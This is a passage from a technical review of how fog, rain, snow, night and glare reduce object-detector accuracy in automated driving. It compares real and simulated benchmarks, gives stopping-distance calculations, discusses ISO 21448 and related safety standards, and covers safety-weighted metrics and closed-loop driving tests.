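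The test is lenient because it follows only the object that the detector recognises best in each picture. If the detector still detects a large nearby car but no longer detects a distant pedestrian, the test registers no failure.

### How little real bad weather there is

Labelled pictures of real bad weather are scarce, as the counts for three widely used test sets show.

| Test set | Fog | Rain | Snow | Sand | Night |
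|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 490 | 1,661 | 496 | – | 487 |
| DAWN | 256 | 187 | 203 | 243 | – |
| Foggy Driving | 101 | – | – | – | – |

The counts for ACDC come from Mahin and colleagues. Those for DAWN come from *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026), which kept the 889 of DAWN's 1,027 images that had clean labels. DAWN has no official split between training and test images, so two studies that report results on it may have used different images.

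BDD100K is much larger, with 100,000 driving videos and one labelled frame from each, but most show ordinary conditions. Its validation set contains 725 rainy pictures and 13 foggy ones, which Michaelis and colleagues considered too few to use. They also found that many pictures labelled as rainy show a wet road but no rain.

Some types of object are even scarcer than pictures. ACDC's rain pictures contain 7,197 cars, but its fog pictures contain only 23 buses and its night pictures only 22 trucks. A detector that finds five of those 22 trucks has a recall of 23 percent, but with so few trucks, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere between about 10 and 45 percent.

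The labels can also bias the result. If people label the foggy picture, a pedestrian hidden by the fog gets no box, so the test doesn't count the miss, whereas a simulated test would. Real test sets labeled this way understate the loss in the conditions where it is worst.

### Losses on real pictures

Michaelis and colleagues tested the effect of real weather by training Faster R-CNN on clear-weather pictures from BDD100K and testing it on 725 clear, 725 rainy and 725 snowy pictures from the same dataset. They kept the sets the same size because average precision tends to fall as a test set grows. The detector's average precision was 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow, a loss of 15 percent in snow and almost nothing in rain, or at least on wet roads. A second copy, trained only on daytime pictures, scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night, a loss of 28 percent.

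Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC without adjustment. The table gives each detector's clear-weather mAP at an intersection over union of 0.5 and the share of that score it lost on ACDC.

| Detector | Clear mAP | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 0.2% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
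| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 28.0 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

DETR, a transformer-based detector, lost a large share of its already poor baseline performance. All five detectors lost the most performance at night.

The zeros for fog appear because the formula counts any gain as zero. Faster R-CNN's mAP rose in fog, from 55.9 to about 60.0. Its score rose from 47.9 to 60.9 for trucks and from 50.8 to 58.2 for buses, though the bus score is based on 23 buses. Its score for pedestrians fell from 49.5 to 44.8, but mAP gives every class the same weight, so the gains for trucks and buses outweighed this drop and the table shows no loss.

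Fog does not make trucks easier to see, so the trucks in ACDC's foggy pictures must be easier to detect for some other reason, perhaps because they are closer or stand more in the open. The clear baseline comes from a different dataset, with other streets and cameras, so each figure in the table mixes the effect of the weather with the effect of changing datasets. Mahin and colleagues say that their design isolates the effect of the environment, but these results suggest that it doesn't. Dong and colleagues had already objected that researchers record real-weather datasets in different cities with different vehicles and sensors, which makes it hard to tell what causes a loss. The BDD100K test avoids most of this problem by taking both sets of images from one dataset, so its smaller losses are more trustworthy, but its weather is milder.

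The next table shows YOLO11m's losses by class. The last two columns give the number of labelled objects in the training pictures and in the night pictures.

| Class | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | In training | At night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.6% | 5.8% | 0% | 22% | 139,549 | 2,000 |
| Pedestrian | 10% | 24% | 10% | 35% | 16,784 | 829 |
| Truck | 0% | 21% | 38% | 91% | 7,424 | 22 |
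| Bus | 0% | 52% | 58% | 78% | 2,732 | 57 |

These figures come from public research models. A detector trained on millions of a manufacturer's own recordings, many of them from rain and darkness, may well lose less, so the figures are not estimates for cars on sale.

### Do simulated losses predict real ones?

The table shows some of the simulated losses beside real ones. The detectors and the scores differ, so a gap between two cells could have many causes, and the order of the conditions is more informative.

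| Condition | Simulated | BDD100K (real) | ACDC (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Faster R-CNN lost 49% at a visibility of about 150 m | too few pictures | Faster R-CNN lost nothing |
| Rain | BEVFormer lost 40% | Faster R-CNN lost 1% | Faster R-CNN lost 19% |
| Snow | BEVFormer lost 86% | Faster R-CNN lost 15% | Faster R-CNN lost 16% |
| Darkness | YOLOv11s first failed at 90% of the maximum, on average | Faster R-CNN lost 28% | Faster R-CNN lost 50% |

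In the simulations, snow is the worst condition and darkness the mildest. In both real datasets, night is the worst.

Simulation fails most clearly here for darkness. Pettersen and Zhu conclude from their simulated night pictures that the detectors can operate effectively at night, but the real night pictures contradict this. Darkening a daytime photograph by computer leaves it unnaturally clean. If every brightness value is cut to a tenth, a coat at 40 and asphalt at 90 become 4 and 9, with no added noise, and a detector can still find the edge between them. A real night picture also contains blur or noise, and headlights overexpose one part of it while the rest stays black.

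Simulated snow, by contrast, overstates the loss, because whitening the whole photograph is harsher than most of the snow that people have photographed and labelled. Fog is harder to judge, because the real fog may have been thinner than the simulated fog, and the labels may have left out the people it hid. The simulated result is at least plausible for dense fog, and the detector that Sun and colleagues trained and tested in a simulated city lost a similar share, 55 percent.

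Simulation could still be useful if the detectors that do better in simulated tests also do better on the road. Michaelis and colleagues provide a small test of this. They trained three versions of Faster R-CNN, one on ordinary pictures, one on copies repainted in the style of artworks, and one on both. They did this for Cityscapes, testing on simulated corruptions, and again for BDD100K, testing on real conditions.

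| Training pictures | Simulated corruptions | Real rain | Real snow | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2 | 27.6 | 23.6 | 21.5 |
| Repainted | 14.7 | 21.0 | 18.7 | 16.8 |
| Both | 17.2 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 22.5 |

The researchers take the results as a sign that simulated and real robustness are connected. The bottom row supports this interpretation, since training on both kinds of picture gave the best result in every column. But the gain was 5 points on simulated corruptions and only 0.4 to 1 point on real conditions.

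The middle row doesn't fit the pattern. Training on repainted pictures alone beat ordinary training by a fifth in the simulated test but did worse by more than a fifth in each of the real ones. It greatly reduces accuracy on clear pictures, and in mild weather that loss outweighs any gain in robustness. In the thickest synthetic fog, training on repainted pictures again scored higher than ordinary training, by 22.5 to 18.7. It might also do better in a real blizzard, but the snowy pictures in BDD100K are apparently not severe enough to show it. A developer who picked a training method by its simulated score alone could end up with a car that detects objects less accurately on most wet days.

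Domain adaptation, which adjusts a detector to foggy pictures without needing labels for them, also helped a lot on synthetic fog but barely helped on real fog. Taylor and colleagues report that one such method, DA-Detect, raised mAP on synthetic fog from 23.4 to 42.3. On the real fog in DAWN, the scores they compared were 20.4 and 21.4. This is a single test on a few hundred pictures, and DAWN differs from Cityscapes in much more than its fog.

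Dong and colleagues are more optimistic and report that their detectors' results in simulated weather are consistent with results on real data. Their simulated weather is more physically based than most, especially for lidar. But, as they point out, the real data available for comparison mix the effects of weather, city and sensor. Overall, simulated tests seem good at exposing weaknesses but poor at predicting how much accuracy a detector will lose on the road.

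### What recurs across the test sets

Detectors lose more accuracy on pedestrians than on cars. In the ACDC tests, this was true of all five detectors in all four conditions. This result agrees with the difference between COCO and Cityscapes and with the physics, since a small or distant object has less contrast and fewer pixels to lose.

Size can't fully explain the losses, because buses lost even more than pedestrians in rain, in snow and at night. Mahin and colleagues say this is because detecting buses depends on good lighting and contrast. A simpler explanation is that buses were the rarest class in training, with one bus for every 51 cars, so the detectors learned less about them. Buses also vary from city to city, so part of the loss may have nothing to do with rain. The fog pictures include only 23 buses, too few to show which explanation is right.

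Michaelis et al. and Dong et al. both found that more accurate detectors usually remain more accurate when conditions get worse. There are exceptions, and detectors with similar scores on clean data may perform quite differently in bad weather. For example, the lidar detectors 3DSSD and PointRCNN scored within a point of each other on clean KITTI data, but PointRCNN averaged 7 points higher under corruption.

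The most harmful type of weather depends on the test set. The effect of rain on detection ranges from no harm in BDD100K to a loss of a fifth or more in ACDC, and the effect of fog ranges from a slight gain in ACDC to a loss of half in synthetic images. A statement such as "fog reduces detection by 30 percent" means little without the visibility, dataset and object class.

Both detectors missed many more pedestrians at night than on clear days, but the boxes they still drew were about as reliable. YOLO11m's recall for pedestrians fell from 55 to 36 percent, while its precision fell only from 75 to 74 percent. Faster R-CNN's recall fell from 59 to 39 percent and its precision from 35 to 31 percent. Kotseruba and Tsotsos likewise found that most of the additional errors in badly exposed pictures were missed objects.

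Cars are an exception. At night, Faster R-CNN's precision for cars fell from 48 to 18 percent, while its recall fell only from 81 to 69 percent. A larger share of its detections were false, either because no car was there or because the box was too inaccurate to count.

Taylor and colleagues cite an experiment that shows the imbalance between missed objects and wrong boxes at a fixed confidence threshold, the kind a car would use. Another version of Faster R-CNN was trained on one driving dataset and tested on another, with the threshold taken from the first. It missed 58 percent of the objects, while only 13 percent of the boxes it kept were wrong. The experiment pooled all kinds of weather, so it is evidence about changed conditions in general, not about bad weather in particular.

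Lowering the confidence threshold recovers some of the missed objects but adds false alarms. In their own tests, they used YOLOv8x, a large detector, without modifying it, and aimed to miss at most 20 percent of the objects. With a single threshold for all the weather in DAWN, the detector missed 25 percent in fog. On BDD100K, with a threshold set on clear days, it missed between 28 and 36 percent at night. Setting a separate threshold for each night-time condition reduced the misses to 20 percent but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per picture. The detector gave between 11 and 18 percent of the objects no matching box even at a confidence of 0.001, so lowering the threshold could not recover them.

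## Why is a missed object a safety hazard and not only lower accuracy?

A detector's accuracy score measures how well it places boxes around objects in images, but safety depends on what the car does. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers cars that behave dangerously even though nothing in them is broken. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm that arises from the behaviour of the whole vehicle. By this definition, a missed pedestrian is not a hazard until the car fails to brake because of the miss. Whether that happens depends on where the pedestrian is, how fast the car is going and how long the miss lasts, and average precision (AP) measures none of these.

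The argument that missing an object in bad weather is hazardous has four premises, each open to a reasonable objection. Numbers in the examples are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

### Averages treat all objects alike

AP gives every labelled object in a class the same weight. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) points out that this penalises a detector as much for missing a distant parked car as for missing a car that brakes hard just ahead. AP also penalises a phantom car directly in front about as much as one 30 m behind, though only the first could cause an emergency stop. mAP, which averages AP over classes, can even rise while the score for pedestrians falls, as happened with Faster R-CNN in real fog.

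A detector that finds more objects overall probably also finds more of the ones that matter. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested each of 16 lidar detectors in the same simulated car and counted its collisions. The correlation between plain AP and the number of collisions had an absolute value of 0.903, so AP is a decent guide for choosing between detectors. But a developer can't learn from a ranking whether the best detector is good enough, or how far away it would detect a child in fog.

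### Distance is time

A car that travels at speed v, reacts after a delay τ and then brakes at a constant rate a needs

d = vτ + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a delay of 0.5 seconds, it covers 10 m before the brakes act. Braking at 7 m/s² on a dry road takes another 29 m, for a total of about 39 m. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², braking takes 50 m and the total is 60 m.

Suppose fog keeps the car from detecting a pedestrian in its lane until the pedestrian is 45 m away. The car stops with 6 m to spare on the dry road, but on the wet road it has 35 m left for braking and hits the pedestrian at about 39 km/h. The table gives the results for other detection distances.

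| Detected at | Impact speed, dry road | Impact speed, wet road | Highest safe speed, wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | stops in time | stops in time | 72 km/h |
| 45 m | stops in time | 39 km/h | 61 km/h |
| 30 m | 39 km/h | 56 km/h | 49 km/h |
| 20 m | 58 km/h | 64 km/h | 39 km/h |

The first few metres of lost detection distance add the most to the impact speed. If the car on the wet road detects the pedestrian at 55 m instead of 60 m, it still hits them at 23 km/h. Rain both lengthens the braking distance and shortens the detection distance.

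A car can compensate for a shorter detection range by slowing down, as a careful human driver does in fog. At 61 km/h, the car on the wet road would have stopped within its 45 m. But to choose a safe speed, the car has to know how far away it can currently detect a pedestrian. A list of detected objects doesn't contain that distance, since the list may be empty because the road is empty or because fog hides what is on it. The right speed also depends on the hardest object to see. A car that can detect trucks at 90 m may still need to drive slowly enough to stop within the 45 m at which it detects pedestrians, and that speed may surprise the drivers behind it.

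### Misses last, and sensors miss together

Fog and glare persist from frame to frame, so a detector with a low average miss rate can still miss an object many times in a row. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1 percent of frames in clear air and 91 percent in dense fog, and that one encounter in ten happens in dense fog and the rest in clear air. The average miss rate is 10 percent, and if the misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be one in 10 billion. But in fog the chance is 0.91¹⁰, or 39 percent, so ten misses in a row happen in about one encounter in 26.

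Additional cameras help less when the same conditions cause them all to miss objects. Two cameras that each miss 10 percent of pedestrians independently would both miss only 1 percent. If fog causes all the misses and both cameras look through it, they could both miss close to 10 percent.

ISO 21448 also distinguishes between single-point weaknesses, which lead directly to hazardous behaviour, and multiple-point weaknesses, which do so only together with a weakness in another component. Developers have a strong incentive to classify a weakness as multiple-point. If two sensors have to fail together and the target is one failure in a million encounters, each sensor needs to achieve only one in a thousand, provided their failures are independent, and that is far easier to test. A passage of the standard reproduced in *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025)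 allows developers to reduce their validation targets in such cases, but only "subject to independence considerations". It would be hard to argue that two cameras in the same fog fail independently. The argument is stronger for a camera and a radar, except in heavy rain, which weakens both.

Tracking can fill short gaps between detections once the tracker has picked up a pedestrian, but before then it can make the delay longer. In the simulated car that Schreier and colleagues built, the planner received an object only after the tracker had followed it for four consecutive frames. At 20 frames per second, this takes 0.2 seconds with a perfect detector. A detector that finds the pedestrian in half the frames, at random, needs an average of 30 frames, or 1.5 seconds, to produce four detections in a row. A car at 20 m/s travels 30 m in that time. Many trackers tolerate a missing frame and would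 be faster, but they would also accept more false alarms.

Fog rarely hides someone for the whole approach. Contrast recovers as the car gets closer, so the typical failure in fog is a late detection, and the stopping-distance calculation is the right way to judge it. Low sun can be worse. On a straight road, the sun and a pedestrian in the car's path each stay in the same part of the image as the car approaches, so glare can hide the pedestrian the whole way.

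### Rare conditions can carry much of the risk

If a condition fills a share p of driving time and multiplies the miss rate by k, its share of all misses is

pk / (pk + 1 − p).

If a detector misses 1 percent of objects in clear air and 20 percent in fog, and fog makes up 1 percent of driving time, its overall miss rate is only 1.19 percent. That average barely shows the problem, although about 17 percent of all misses (0.2/1.19) happen in fog.

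However, 83 percent of the misses occur in ordinary weather, so a developer with a limited budget might prevent more of them by improving the detector in general. There may also be fewer pedestrians out in fog. If there were half as many per hour, fog's share of the misses would drop to 9 percent.

Some misses are more likely to cause harm than others. Clear-weather misses are more often isolated frames that a tracker can bridge, while misses in fog last longer and often coincide with a wet road. The 17 percent could therefore account for a larger share of collisions, though how much larger depends on how much the car slows down. Risk also varies from person to person. Someone who crosses the road every morning in a foggy valley faces the 20 percent miss rate, whatever the national average is.

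### Human drivers and false alarms

People also see badly in fog and glare. ISO allows developers to derive an acceptance criterion from traffic statistics, such as one accident per given number of kilometres, so a driverless car that is no better than a human in fog might meet it.

A detector's performance in fog has to be compared with human performance in fog. An average of human performance over all weather would be too strict a standard for a foggy morning and too lenient for a sunny one. Human performance is also hard to turn into a requirement for a detector because, as Pettersen and Zhu note, people and detectors fail in different ways. For example, a driver dazzled by the sun usually knows it and can lower the visor or slow down. In driver assistance, poor human vision does not justify poor detection, because the driver is the system's backup.

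The strongest engineering objection is that avoiding every miss would produce constant false alarms, which ISO 21448 also treats as a hazard. Its example of a triggering condition (a circumstance that turns a weakness into hazardous behaviour) is an emergency braking system on a highway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, classify unneeded braking as a loss of reliability rather than safety, but it clearly reduces safety too when a truck is close behind.

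Even a very low false-alarm rate causes frequent unneeded stops. At 20 frames per second, one phantom pedestrian per 100,000 frames means a stop every 83 minutes. Waiting for several consecutive detections removes most phantoms if they are brief, but it also delays the response to real pedestrians. Developers therefore have to weigh missed objects against false alarms, and the right balance depends on speed, traffic and weather.

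### How the standards divide the problem

The older standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Developers who use it rate each risk by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved can control it. According to ISO, the standard assumes that the intended function is safe and that danger arises only when the system deviates from it. This assumption overlooks a camera that is working as designed but is blinded by low sun.

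ISO 21448 was written to address that gap. It covers insufficient performance, such as a sensor's limited range, and insufficient specification, such as a design that omits an uncommon road sign. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while a hands-free system with known perception problems is steering. The first edition, published in 2022, extended a 2019 document to all levels of driving automation.

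The two standards can lead to different conclusions about the same component. ISO 26262 assigns the rating QM to parts whose failure poses so little risk that ordinary quality management is enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) warns that a perception module with this rating may still create a hazard by failing to recognise an object, even without a hardware or software fault.

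Some cases belong to both standards. Possenti and colleagues assign a broken amplifier or crashed firmware to ISO 26262 and scattering in fog to ISO 21448. They place a cracked lens with moisture condensing inside it between the two, because the crack is a fault and the humidity is an environmental condition.

Neither standard was designed around machine learning. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both to AI components. Developers have to build an assurance argument, a reasoned, evidence-based case that the component is safe enough for its purpose. They derive safety requirements for the model, analyse the training and test data for gaps, and collect data on the road to reassess the argument periodically. If a detector's data lacks glare images, developers have to document the gap as a safety issue, which might otherwise have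 been left to the training team.

ISO/PAS 8800 sets no required detection rate for fog or any other condition. ISO explains that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements. The standard also leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle level. In practice, much of the evidence comes from tests. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that generates simulated scenes and counts a scene as a triggering condition if the vehicle violates a safety limit at any moment in it. The logged results are evidence that the developer has tested for known weaknesses.

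UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case for the whole vehicle, with explicit claims, arguments and evidence, and measurements during operation to detect when a claim no longer holds. It too lets the developer set the pass mark. A company could claim that its car is safe in low sun, but it would have to justify that claim and keep checking it while the car is in use.

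### Low sun, step by step

In ISO 21448 terms, low sun is a triggering condition. It activates a performance insufficiency, namely the camera's limited dynamic range or the detector's lack of training on glare. This causes an output insufficiency (a pedestrian missing from the object list), which leads to hazardous behaviour (the car doesn't brake). Harm follows only if neither the pedestrian nor anyone else can prevent the collision.

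The table shows how the steps of ISO 21448 apply to this case, with example entries for an invented driverless shuttle.

| Step | The low-sun case |
|---|---|
| Specification and design | The shuttle carries passengers through a city by day at up to 50 km/h, using cameras. |
| Hazards | It fails to brake for a pedestrian. The developer estimates the severity and decides how much residual risk is acceptable. |
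| Insufficiencies and triggering conditions | The camera saturates when the sun is low and nearly straight ahead. A wet road makes this worse. |
| Modifications | The developer adds a radar, limits the speed in glare, or keeps the shuttle off east–west streets near sunrise and sunset. |
| Test strategy | The team sets the number of approaches to test, the sun heights and the road surfaces. |
| Known scenarios | A dummy crosses in front of the sun. The team checks the sensors, the planner, the brakes and then the whole shuttle. |
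| Unknown scenarios | On long drives, the team looks for cases that nobody listed, such as the sun's reflection in a glass façade. |
| Release decision | The team compares the remaining risk with the level it accepted at the start. |
| Operation | The operator monitors near misses. A new kind of glare failure sends the team back to the design. |

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes the vehicle's response as the criterion for passing such a test. The shuttle passes if the camera misses the dummy but the radar makes it brake in time, and it fails if it detects the dummy correctly but too late.

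Collecting enough evidence is difficult. To show with 95 percent confidence that the shuttle fails in fewer than one in 1,000 low-sun approaches, the team needs about 3,000 approaches without a failure. To show that it fails in fewer than one in a million, the team needs about 3 million, and the sun is low for only a short time each day. Simulation can supply that many approaches, but simulated sunlight left BEVFormer's score unchanged, so a pass in simulation may be weak evidence.

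There is also no agreed way to derive a requirement for the detector from an acceptable accident rate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO 21448 for this. The standard suggests breaking down a risk target for the vehicle into verifiable performance for each component, but it is vague about how to do so and only mentions the statistical methods needed. Pettersen and Zhu likewise find no standardised safety thresholds for object detection in bad weather. A developer can therefore follow every step and still choose a lenient requirement. ISO has marked ISO 21448 for revision, and did the same for ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

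### Weighting objects by danger

Researchers have tried to repair the accuracy score itself by giving dangerous objects more weight. Ceccarelli and Montecchi calculate three values for each object, based on its current distance from the car, how close it will pass if both keep their speed and direction, and how soon. Each value has the form

κ = max(0, 1 − x²/Z²),

where x is the distance or time and Z is a limit beyond which the value is zero. The object's overall weight combines the three:

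κ = 1 − (1 − κ_distance)(1 − κ_passing)(1 − κ_time).

Safety-weighted recall is the total weight of the objects the detector found, divided by the total weight of all real objects. The weights in the numerator are based on the detector's estimates of position and speed, and those in the denominator on the true values. A matching version of precision penalises phantom objects more if they appear close to the car or on course to pass close to it.

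Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s with a child in its path 30 m ahead. Nine parked cars stand in a car park about 45 m ahead and 15 m to the side. With limits of 50 m for distance, 10 m for passing distance and 2 seconds for time, the child has a weight of 1 and each parked car 0.1. Detector A finds all nine cars but misses the child. Detector B finds the child and five of the cars. The last column repeats the calculation with a time limit of 4 seconds. Both calculations assume accurate position and speed estimates.

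| Detector | Ordinary recall | Weighted, 2 s limit | Weighted, 4 s limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, misses the child | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| B, finds the child | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

With the 2-second limit, the weighting correctly ranks B first. With a 4-second limit, each parked car's weight rises to 0.72 because the moving car will pass it in 2.25 seconds, and the detector that misses the child ranks first again. Ceccarelli and Montecchi tried both limits, among other settings.

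Their own experiment shows that such choices can change how detectors rank. They ranked nine detectors on the nuScenes dataset, for cars only, under 1,500 combinations of limits. The ranking differed from the ordinary AP ranking in 567 combinations when a predicted centre had to lie within half a metre of the true one, and in 1,425 when the tolerance was 4 m. However, many detectors were nearly tied, so a changed ranking does not necessarily mean a real difference in safety. In one example with the half-metre tolerance, the first and second places swapped although the two detectors differed by only 0.005 in AP and less than 0.001 in the weighted score.

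Other metrics derive the weights differently. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) marks zones where a collision is possible, penalises undetected objects there, and accounts for how long detection took. One result with an mAP of 0.22 got a safety score of 0.58, while another with an mAP of 0.37 got 0.47. *EPSM* (2025) scores lane and object detection together, because an error in the lane's position changes which objects are dangerous.

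Philion and colleagues used a planner trained on recorded drives, instead of hand-made weights, to judge which detection errors matter. They ran it twice on each scene, once with the true objects and once with those the detector found. Their metric measures how much the planned positions differ over the next four seconds, so a missed car counts only if missing it changes the plan. In scenes where the standard metrics disagreed with theirs, human judges favored theirs 79 percent of the time. This tests whether the metric matches people's intuition about traffic, which could be wrong.

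Schreier and colleagues ran a more relevant test, comparing metrics with simulated collisions. Weighting AP by the inverse of each object's distance raised its correlation with collisions from 0.903 to 0.955. A measure that compared planned paths, much as Philion and colleagues do but with a simpler formula, reached only 0.770. Distance weighting seems to help, but the evidence is thin. The study tested only 16 detectors, made from eight designs at two stages of training, so the correlation of 0.903 has a margin of error from roughly 0.74 to 0.97. Distance weighting also lowered the correlation with the overall driving score, because it gives higher scores to detectors that produce cautious cars, which complete less of their route. All the detectors used lidar, and the study did not examine the effect of weather.

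The weights are especially doubtful for pedestrians. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing formulas could identify the dangerous objects in simulated accidents. Time to collision, the most widely used formula, identified only 3 percent of the critical pedestrians. A child standing at the kerb, for example, is not on a collision course until they step out. The best existing formula had an F1 score of 0.39. A new one designed for pedestrians reached 0.57 but still missed more than half of the critical pedestrians.

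A model trained on labelled examples did much better, with an F1 score above 0.9 across all types of road user. But the researchers chose its decision threshold on the test data, which inflates the score. They also had to create the labels themselves, partly from the existing formulas, because there is no standard definition of a critical object.

Safety-weighted metrics can understate the danger of fog because they usually give more weight to nearby objects, which lose the least contrast. Ceccarelli and Montecchi found that their weighted scores were generally higher than plain AP because distant, difficult objects counted for less. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) gives the example of a 30 m limit, beyond which distance adds nothing to an object's weight. This is half the stopping distance of the car on the wet road at 20 m/s. A metric with such a limit could fall only slightly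 in fog even though the car no longer detects pedestrians in time to stop. A more direct measure would be the distance at which the detector reliably finds a pedestrian in each kind of weather. Developers can compare that distance with the stopping distance on the same road.

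## What happens to the decisions of a complete driving system?

A detector can miss an object without changing how the car drives. If fog hides a parked van for half a second while the car is already slowing for a bend, the planner would probably have chosen the same speed had it seen the van. But a small perception error can also lead to a larger driving error. If glare shifts the apparent edge of the road by 30 cm in every frame, the car may steer onto the kerb even though the detector found every object.

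Detector scores cannot distinguish these cases, and some systems don't need a list of objects. An end-to-end model learns to turn sensor data into a planned path or steering commands, so it is best judged by how it drives.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the model plans a path for each frame of a recorded drive, and researchers compare the plan with the path that the recorded driver took. The usual measure is the L2 error,

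L2 = (1/T) Σ_t ‖p̂_t − p_t‖,

where p̂_t is the planned position at time t, p_t is the recorded position and T is the number of positions compared. In the version that *iPad* (2025) uses, the plan covers two seconds with two positions per second.

A plan can have a low L2 error and still be unsafe. Suppose the recorded driver passed a pedestrian with 50 cm to spare. A plan that runs 60 cm closer would hit the pedestrian with an error of only 0.6 m, while a plan that runs 1 m further out would miss with an error of 1 m. Averaging also hides rare mistakes, since a plan that is 3 m off in one frame out of a hundred raises the average by only 3 cm.

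Errors also cannot build up in an open-loop test, because the next frame comes from the recording regardless of the model's output. In a closed-loop test, the model's decisions determine the next frame.

If a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase travels at 30 km/h with its front wheels turned one degree too far, it drifts about 20 cm off course in the first second and nearly 2 m in three seconds. If the error instead switches between left and right in every frame, the car hardly drifts. Both errors have the same average size, so an open-loop comparison of steering angles would score them equally. In a closed loop, the model may also detect that the car has drifted off-centre and steer it back. *Bench2Drive*, a 2024 paper that introduced a closed-loop benchmark, argues that replaying recordings cannot fully reflect how well a model drives.

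### A real car with artificial weather

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared tests on recordings with live tests on a full-size car. They used 41 ways to degrade camera images and 31 ways to degrade lidar data, including fog, rain, snow and strong sun. They applied these first to recordings. They then applied the ones the computer could run in real time to live sensor data from a Volkswagen Passat on a public street with a 30 km/h limit. An end-to-end model steered the car from camera images. In separate runs, a modular system grouped lidar points into objects and planned a path around them.

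Results on the recordings poorly predicted how the system drove. Some camera degradations caused only small average errors on the recordings but led to lane departures or collisions in closed-loop driving. The lidar degradations consistently reduced the number of objects detected, but these losses only weakly predicted driving failures.

The low speed may explain part of the lidar result. A car at 30 km/h can stop in about 9 m on a dry road, so it mainly needs to detect nearby objects. The simplified weather simulation deletes lidar points at random, distant ones more often than near ones. A car on a motorway would need those distant points much more.

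The experiment cannot show that cameras are more fragile than lidar, because the two systems also planned differently. The street had no junctions or pedestrian crossings, so the results mostly concern staying on the road and avoiding parked cars.

In a simulated test, Schreier and colleagues compared detectors under the same conditions and found that those with higher average precision had fewer collisions. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested the same system under different conditions, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. A detector's score could help in choosing between detectors without showing which weather is most dangerous.

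### Closed-loop tests in simulation

Most closed-loop tests use a simulator. Bench2Drive runs in CARLA and has 220 routes of about 150 m, each with one dangerous situation. Its main measure is the driving score, which for each route is the share completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction.

A cautious car and a dangerous one can get the same driving score. If hitting a pedestrian halves a route's score, a car that stops halfway because it can't see in the fog and a car that hits a pedestrian but finishes the route both score 50. Researchers need to report collisions separately, because a collision could kill someone while a stopped car is a nuisance.

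*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with Bench2Drive's comfort score, which mostly measured how long a car stood still. Across eight models, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with stationary time. The paper's corrected version, based on distance, reduced this to 0.06. Under the original score, a model that stopped the car whenever its cameras failed could appear to give an unusually smooth ride.

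According to *SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Bench2Drive-Robust tests closed-loop driving under disturbances that a model may face in use. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that ran five models on the same ten Bench2Drive routes with clean images and with severe artificial noise. Using the same routes isolates the effect of the noise, but with only ten, a single failure changes the success rate by 10 percentage points. Noise also imitates a dark street better than it imitates fog or glare.

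In real driving, several conditions often change at once. Mallak and Maalouf tested closed-loop driving in the VISTA simulator while changing up to three of five factors at a time: surroundings, season, weather, time of day and the mix of road users. Simply giving a model several consecutive frames did not beat the best single-frame model. Consecutive frames can contain extra evidence when an image is noisy, but a model has to learn to use it.

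### Path errors and collisions

*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) measured path errors and collisions under the same corruptions. The study applied six conditions at three severities to recordings from the nuScenes dataset, using 250 driving scenarios and 5,689 frames for each condition. The test is open-loop, so a collision means the planned path overlaps a recorded road user, and nobody swerves or brakes in response.

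UniAD and VAD are end-to-end models that use cameras but no language. The other models in the table are built on a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Each cell gives the average path error in metres, followed by the collision rate.

| Model | Clean | Fog | Rain | Snow | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 / 0.13% | 0.81 / 0.56% | 0.91 / 0.59% | 1.05 / 0.69% | 1.18 / 1.18% |
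| VAD | 0.72 / 0.22% | 0.75 / 0.30% | 0.81 / 0.53% | 1.11 / 0.89% | 0.96 / 0.62% |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 / 0.29% | 0.81 / 0.44% | 0.77 / 0.46% | 0.86 / 0.49% | 0.77 / 0.38% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 / 0.58% | 1.08 / 0.57% | 1.09 / 0.57% | 1.10 / 0.58% | 1.09 / 0.54% |
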